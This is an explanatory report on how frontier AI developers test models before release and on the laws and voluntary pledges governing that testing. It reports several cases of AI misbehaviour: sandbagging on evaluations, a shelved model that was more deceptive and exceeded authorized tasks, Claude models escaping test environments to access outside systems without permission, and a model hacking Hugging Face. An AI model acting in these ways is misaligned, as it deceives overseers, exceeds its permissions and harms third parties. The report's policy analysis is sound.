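# Safety testing before release by frontier AI developers and the legal duties that bear on it

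## What testing before release involves and what a law can demand of it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could make severe harm more likely, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer networks. They publish some of what they find. The practice began voluntarily. METR, a research group that itself evaluates models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of capability requires stronger protection, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI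 Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published them.

Legislators then built on the practice. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the largest models, and a Code of Practice sets out steps they can take to meet them. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), enforcement in Europe starts in August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether the law should demand more depends a good deal on what the tests can show.

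### How a round of testing works

A round of testing starts with a threat model, a written account of who might use the AI model to cause severe harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the large developers' industry body, describes the method for cyberattacks. Analysts begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and study precedents like the NotPetya malware. They write scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the likely damage. Then they split the attack into steps and look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most would-be attackers now fail. They also record their assumptions about the attacker's skill, because help that greatly improves a novice's chances may add little to what a state's hackers can already do.

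Developers then run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can do the things identified in the threat model. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, and its low score would then reflect its refusal rather than its ability. So testers often use a version with the refusals reduced, give it tools, try many prompts and sometimes train it further on the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends matching this effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. It also warns of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

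The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it set in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as METR quotes it, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which puts a model at the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The first is the ability to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

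Developers usually compromise by basing thresholds on a model's capabilities, because the alternatives have drawbacks. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A threshold based on estimated risk would address the danger more directly, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. Some developers define thresholds by outcomes, asking how far a model advances a particular harmful scenario, but they struggle to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete. Capability thresholds can also be imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks leave words like "significant" undefined, so developers must use their own judgement and outsiders have trouble comparing companies' thresholds.

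When a model reaches a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards and seldom shelves the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes one group of safeguards, which aims to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model altogether. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists others: filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Developers also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the model's refusals.

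Testers then attack the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates this work from the earlier capability tests, which use any realistic means to find the upper limit of what the model can do without safeguards. Safeguard tests check what a user can still get out of the protected model, mainly by clever prompting. Developers should repeat them whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change.

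Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Most developers keep testers separate from the teams that build the model, and some also separate them from the executives who decide. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. When the developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI followed this sequence with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber level, and the company "significantly strengthened" its protections before release.

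### What the different tests can show

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment. One of these, a relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model is weaker than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, it should be safe enough too. If it is about as strong as a model that safeguards made safe, the same safeguards should be enough. Anthropic made the first kind of comparison in July 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Claude Fable 5.1 fits the second less closely. Anthropic reported that its cyber performance met or exceeded that of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and designed its safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, while allowing some searching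 for vulnerabilities.

Such comparisons take days. They cannot show that a model is safe if it is more capable than all earlier models, and they carry over any mistake in the assessment of the older model. A model can also perform ordinarily on general tests yet be much more capable than its predecessors in one dangerous area. Small improvements also add up, so many developers set in advance an amount of improvement, or a period of time, after which they test in full regardless.

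A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill that experts think an attacker needs and usually lacks. Laboratory troubleshooting is a common example for biological weapons. If the model lacks the skill and the skill is necessary, the model does not remove the bottleneck. This conclusion can be wrong because experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, an attacker may combine two models with complementary strengths, or better tools may give the same model the skill some months after release. Finding that the model has the skill is also only weak evidence of danger, since other obstacles may remain. The assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying.

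In a threat simulation assessment, testers carry out a large part of an attack using harmless substitutes and measure how much the model helps. This is the most direct evidence available because it does not require guessing which step is hardest. The simulation still differs from a real attack because law and safety rule out the most dangerous steps, and because the study supplies a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. If the study finds no effect, that may mean only that it had too few participants to detect one.

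These assessments draw on three main methods, and the more expensive ones generally give stronger evidence. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but they provide the least evidence about the world outside the test. Red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to elicit harmful behavior from the model, costs more because it usually needs experts. It finds problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it does not by itself show how common those problems are. Uplift studies are the most expensive. Researchers give one group access to the model, leave another without it (often with only web search), and compare how well the groups do. A good uplift study gives the strongest evidence on whether a model helps people cause harm, though a careless one may well be less informative than a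 good benchmark.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and wants to know whether it would help novices make a known biological weapon. The developer released Heron's predecessor, which scored 58% on a biology benchmark, without special safeguards. Heron scores 71%, so the developer cannot use the comparison to conclude that Heron is also safe to release without them.

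The developer next tests Heron on troubleshooting failed experiments, which is a bottleneck. Professional virologists average 60% on the question set, and the developer sets its alarm line at 50% to leave a margin. Heron scores 31% in its ordinary form, with its refusals intact, and 46% with them removed. With search tools and better prompts it reaches 57%, which is above the line. The model was the same in all three runs, and a developer that stopped after the second would have reported that Heron was below the line.

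So the developer runs an uplift study with 100 novices and a harmless laboratory procedure. Of the 50 with only a web search, 6 finish (12%). Of the 50 with Heron, 14 do (28%). The difference is 16 percentage points, but with groups this small a standard 95% confidence interval runs from under 1 point to about 31, so Heron may help hardly at all or a great deal. A 16-point difference in a well-equipped laboratory also does not translate directly into risk, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed outside the study. To be cautious, the developer treats the threshold as reached.

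The developer adds a filter. Testers then send 1,000 dangerous requests, and 3 get a useful answer. But if each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, so the developer also suspends accounts that keep trying. It then tests again, releases Heron and publishes a system card.

The company itself chose the alarm threshold, the amount of elicitation, the size of the study and the acceptable failure rate. A law could regulate any of these choices or leave them all to the company.

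### The risks and companies that the laws cover

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines with unusual precision. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

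- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Because of the condition about oversight, SB 53's cyberattack category would seem to exclude an attack that a person closely directs, however much the model helped. Developers' frameworks, by contrast, commonly cover a model that helps an unskilled person conduct a cyberattack.

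The European term is "systemic risk", which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The definition includes no casualty figure. The Code of Practice narrows it by naming four risks that every signatory must assess, which Kodama and Chen list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation has no counterpart in the Californian list.

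Coverage under both laws depends on training compute, measured in operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework and summaries of risk assessments, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

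The EU threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter still expected only about 5 to 15 providers to be covered, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

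### Five things a law can demand

The lightest demand is disclosure, which requires the developer to publish what it tested and what it found. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of this kind. Heron's developer would have to report its 57%, but a company that had stopped testing at 46% could comply by truthfully reporting that figure.

A law can also require a developer to follow its own framework. If Heron's developer had promised an uplift study for any model above the alarm line, skipping the study would be an offence, and in California the fine can reach $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework, so it can promise little, or revise the framework later as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

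A duty to run tests removes that choice, because the law, or a regulator under it, requires evaluations of a stated quality whatever the framework contains. The EU Code, for example, calls for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Someone then has to decide which methods meet that standard, in a field where methods change within months.

The fourth demand is that developers admit outsiders, who can do two different jobs. An auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law required, such as carrying out the uplift study. An independent evaluator tests the model itself, and might get a score of 64% from Heron where the company got 57%. The EU Code provides for independent evaluators, except when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

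Finally, a law can prohibit a developer from releasing a model until a public body approves it. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires this. Signatories of the Code may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they decide that themselves and report their decision to the EU's AI Office.

A law can make a stronger demand without making the weaker ones. A government could insist on approval and keep every result secret, or require testing and never look at a framework. In practice, the debate centers on four positions. Supporters of voluntary testing would impose none of the five duties for now and would let developers work out shared standards through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Supporters of a disclosure duty would make developers publish their frameworks and results and keep to what they have published. Supporters of mandatory testing would require the evaluations by law and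 give independent evaluators access to the models. Supporters of government testing would have a public body examine the most capable models before release, with the power to hold them back.

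## The case for voluntary testing under shared industry standards

Supporters of voluntary testing mostly agree that the most capable models can be dangerous and that developers should test them before release. They object to making such testing a legal duty, at least for now. Some doubt that legislators can write rules that will still make sense when they take effect. Others, particularly outside the United States, worry about what their country would lose if it legislated alone.

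### Why supporters would leave testing to developers

Developers know their models best. They have the weights, the training records and the earlier versions, and they can remove a model's refusals before a test. In the invented example, Heron's score rose from 31% to 46% after its developer removed its refusals, and someone testing the public version would have struggled to get the same result. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, after six companies signed a safety accord with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters the models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to get into, and praised the "tremendous self-policing" among developers.

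Much of the knowledge gap exists because outsiders lack access that developers can grant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. It proposes giving them an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents, which several chief executives have promised to do. The knowledge gap is therefore a much stronger objection to a regulator that tests from a distance than to a law that would put qualified outsiders inside the company.

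Supporters also point out that testing methods change faster than statutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an explainer on red teaming from October 2023 and, from the summer of 2026, briefs on securing AI agents, testing models in many languages, and agents that use biological tools. A law written in 2023 around the answers a chatbot gives might have been no use for agents. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, argues that recent progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to work out best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards, and it says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

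This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all, since a law can require testing and leave the methods to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU does with its Code of Practice. Supporters of voluntary testing can answer that someone must still decide which methods are good enough, and that a cautious regulator may keep requiring outdated tests because they are easy to check.

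Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that each new generation of models will inevitably carry additional risks. If the government abandons its light-touch approach now, he argues, it will probably enact still harsher rules when the next generation arrives, and rigid rules could "smother" the technology before anyone understands its benefits. But a serious accident under a voluntary system might also lead to harsher rules than a modest duty passed earlier. Londoño does not defend every kind of light-touch testing, and in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), he criticized the administration for keeping its own testing framework secret.

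### Whether a country would lose access by legislating alone

Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, made the access argument in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and called such a duty counter-productive. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

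UK AISI, like its American counterpart CAISI, tests models by agreement with their developers, most of which are American. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to models. A legal duty might then leave the British government knowing less about new models than it does now.

The argument depends on whether developers would leave. Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union. But Meta's complaint was about data-protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training. The episode makes it plausible that a developer would stay out of a market because of regulation, but it does not show that a testing duty would be enough. A duty that required no more than developers already do for the EU would presumably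 add little to their burden, whereas one that required separate British tests and a British approval would add more.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Other governments have tried to deal with the problem together. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. If enough countries adopted the same duty, a developer could not avoid it by giving up one small market, and Reynolds's objection would mostly be to acting before other countries do.

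That argument also applies poorly to the United States, because developers based in California cannot easily withhold their models from California. American opponents of a duty argue instead that testing rules would slow US companies in a race with China. Reynolds himself said that much of the race is between those two powers. How much a duty would slow anyone depends on its design. The larger companies already run tests of this kind, and a requirement to wait for a public body's approval would delay releases far more than a requirement to test.

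### How the Frontier Model Forum works

If the law does not set standards, someone else has to, and the main body doing so is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three conditions for membership: a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, must have a track record of safety, and must intend to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum's board consists of one executive from each of the six companies. Notable non-members include xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), the French developer Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and every Chinese developer. Some of the best models that anyone can download and modify come from China, so an industry standard that covers only the Forum's members misses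 an important part of the industry.

The Forum works through groups on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In the biology group, for example, experts from the companies and from outside met every two months to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum turned these discussions into briefs, including one on a common biosafety threshold. Members can use these briefs in their own frameworks. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, which pays for a secretariat and research but would hardly cover a laboratory that could check members' results. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from developers and philanthropists that has paid outside researchers to build new tests, including a virology benchmark.

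A March 2025 brief from the group covers how much developers should reveal about biological tests. Publishing everything could give an attacker useful information or draw attention to a method that works. The brief therefore sorts information into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted networks of experts, and private. For Heron, the developer might publish the 57% score and a description of the test, show the questions to biosecurity specialists, and keep the prompts that produced the most dangerous answers within the company.

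The scheme answers an objection to full disclosure, but the brief reflects what members think they should share, and each developer applies it to its own results. A company has an honest reason to withhold details that are dangerous, but it also has a commercial reason to withhold those that are merely embarrassing, and an outsider who sees only the public tier cannot tell which reason applied. The middle tier helps with this only if the experts in the trusted network are free to say that a public summary is misleading.

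The Forum treats outside testing similarly. Its technical report *Third-Party Assessments*, published in August 2025, is part of a series of guidance for members on how to put their frameworks into practice. None of the three conditions for membership requires a company to let outsiders test its models.

Sharing information among competitors may be the Forum's most distinctive contribution. In March 2025 its members signed an information-sharing agreement covering vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data. Threats include the people trying to steal or manipulate models and the methods they use. Capabilities of concern include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act autonomously. If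 one company finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, all of them can fix it before attackers learn of it. A law that only required each developer to report to a regulator would not achieve this as quickly.

After the agreement, the Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing and incident response in May. Its annual report describes the categories but gives no count of what members exchanged, so the public has little basis for judging how well the agreement works.

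The Frontier Model Forum has published a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that organizations may now assess the same jailbreak differently and spend time fixing minor ones first. Under the framework, an assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Suppose one jailbreak makes a model write a working attack on a hospital network but takes an expert a month to reproduce, while another takes seconds and produces only textbook material. A company that only counted successful jailbreaks would treat these two as equal, but the four scores would distinguish them.

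Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the first version, and the Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings. This is a strong example of voluntary standard-setting, because specialists from rival companies agreed on a common measure for a problem that legislators would have had trouble describing. The measure does not specify what a company must do about a jailbreak with a high rating.

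### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, want a body with a broader role. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies want it running around the turn of the year, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

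The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. One advantage of this model is that people who work in an industry can write detailed rules for it and update them without waiting for a legislature. But most US firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises its work. The companies' planned authority would have no public supervisor, and its founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Unless the law or the companies' customers required membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

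According to Stan, the three companies first sought a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Some of those building the voluntary system thus seem to regard it as the best option available to them for now. That weakens any claim that developers, who know the technology best, think a government role is a mistake.

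### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes further on outside checks than the Forum does. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Each company should set up four layers of control:

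- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks among others;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

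The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law later. In December the signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards are due, but they have no deadline for finishing their work.

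The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is ambiguous enough that a company can keep its promise by hiring an auditor who never tests the model. The December commitment mentions only an auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds another gap in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the objection is sound. More than 100 researchers and practitioners made similar demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with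 the developers, and no payment that depends on the findings. They also say that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator. The Standards Authority might fill the gap by certifying auditors, though developers would then run the body that decides who is qualified to audit them.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato's Londoño (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was only "a start".

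### The Paris Call and the gaps between the pledges

International pledges commit companies to less. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The companies promise outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. They also promise shutdown mechanisms and alerts about serious incidents. The declaration contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. In December several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, which *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes as ten principles for "responsible development".

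Each of these arrangements has a different membership:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI / SpaceX | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes |

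Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all three. A voluntary system lets a company choose the promises it finds easiest to keep, and the company that most needs a standard may not sign one. Supporters can fairly reply that laws have gaps too. California's SB 53 does not require developers below its revenue threshold to publish a safety framework, and neither Californian nor European law stops someone elsewhere from building a dangerous model.

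### Whether companies act on bad test results

The best evidence for the voluntary view is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the release planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

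GPT-6.1 Astra did not need a regulator's approval, and shelving it during intense competition was presumably expensive. The decision also relied on evidence that developers are best placed to gather, since deception and a tendency to exceed instructions may show up only in long trials with full access. After this decision, it is hard to argue that companies never let test results override commercial plans.

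Still, it is one decision by one company, made under considerable pressure after several developers had just disclosed serious incidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and similar testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The public is also much more likely to learn of a model that a company held back than of a bad result that a company accepted.

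There is some evidence of the latter at OpenAI. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had the knowledge that the case for voluntary testing relies on, but the company did not act on it. The two episodes suggest that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but that whether they do depends heavily on who is in charge and what else is happening at the time.

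### How well companies kept their earlier pledges

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including a promise to test their systems internally and externally before release, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the signatories on how far their public disclosures showed them keeping eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero.

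The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so these figures do not show that companies broke half of their promises. A company may protect its weights well while saying little about how. The signatories also included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not train the most capable models, so the average is a poor guide to frontier developers. The study does show that, two years on, outsiders could not confirm that most signatories had done what they promised. For a system that relies on reputation to keep companies honest, that is nearly as damaging as proof of a breach, because customers and journalists cannot punish a company for a breach they cannot detect.

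The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to check because it called for a specific document by a set date. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, but two came from Nvidia and Magic, which were not among the original sixteen, so only ten of the sixteen had published one. IBM and Mistral were among those that had not. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, yet a quarter of the frameworks that METR surveyed contained no conditions for halting a release.

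Supporters can call this a success by the standards of voluntary agreements. Almost no company had a safety framework before September 2023, but by the end of 2025 most of the leading Western developers had adopted one without being forced to. California legislators could hardly have required companies to publish frameworks if the companies had not first worked out what a framework was. Most of the companies that failed to publish one did not have the most capable models.

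The pledge worked less well when people disagreed about what it meant. *Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking it, because the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Neither side could take the dispute to anyone with the authority to decide it, and it ended unresolved.

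### What happens to a company that breaks its word

None of the current pledges carries a penalty. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. A company that misses the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor will face difficult questions and perhaps the president's anger, but it will not be fined.

Supporters reply that developers already have strong reasons to be careful. Large customers avoid suppliers that cause security breaches, and investors read the risk disclosures. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. In a negligence case, a court may also count a company's departure from an accepted industry standard against it. On this view, shared standards gain legal force without a legislature writing a testing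 rule.

These pressures mostly work after harm has occurred, whereas testing before release is supposed to prevent it. They also work best when a court can trace the harm to one company and the company can afford to pay for it. An engineered epidemic might not meet either condition. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants both legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of decisions that developers make in a race. A careful developer pays for its own tests and delays, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. An industry standard can reduce that problem if every serious competitor follows it, but this still leaves the question of how to bring in a competitor that refuses.

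### Whether competitors may lawfully agree on safety

Competitors that agree on how to behave can also face claims under competition law. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

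The suit concerns the pace of development, and its claims do not obviously extend to shared testing methods. The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, not prices. The legal risk grows as a standard becomes more demanding, so it is greatest for the commitments that would do most for safety. Customers lose nothing if rivals agree on how to measure a jailbreak, but they have fewer products to choose from if rivals agree not to release any model above a certain threshold, even for a good reason.

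Developers disagree about how much the antitrust risk matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might well be enough for common tests and warnings about threats. An agreement to hold models back would be legally safer if a statute required the delay, because a company that complies with a statute is not conspiring with its rivals.

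## The case for a duty to disclose tests

Supporters of a disclosure duty accept much of the argument against writing tests into law, including that testing methods change quickly and that developers understand their models better than officials do. But they think a government that does not yet know which tests to require should still make companies disclose their test results, and should punish those that lie about them.

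*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes this argument. It says legislators face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence that legislators lack. Companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and later laws build on the results. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Singer and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also worked on, so they are defending an approach they helped to design.

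Most large developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, so the argument depends on what compulsion adds. A voluntary system can penalize candor, because a company that reports an alarming result may lose customers to a rival that ran the same test and kept quiet. A common duty removes that advantage. It also fixes a date. Under California's SB 53 the report is due no later than the release, so a dispute like the one over Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could now go to court. (A company might still argue that an early release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.)

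How useful the evidence is will depend on the tests, and California may collect a lot of results that are hard to compare. The preamble to SB 53 calls for "standardized" reporting, but the law sets no common format or measure. Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 57% on troubleshooting failed experiments, and another reports 40% on different questions without disabling its model's refusals. An official could not tell from these figures which model is more dangerous. The state would still learn which tests companies rely on and where their methods differ.

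The argument also appeals to people who are usually wary of regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What California requires

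SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. It must also explain how the results affect the developer's safeguards and its decision to release the model. Finally, it must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

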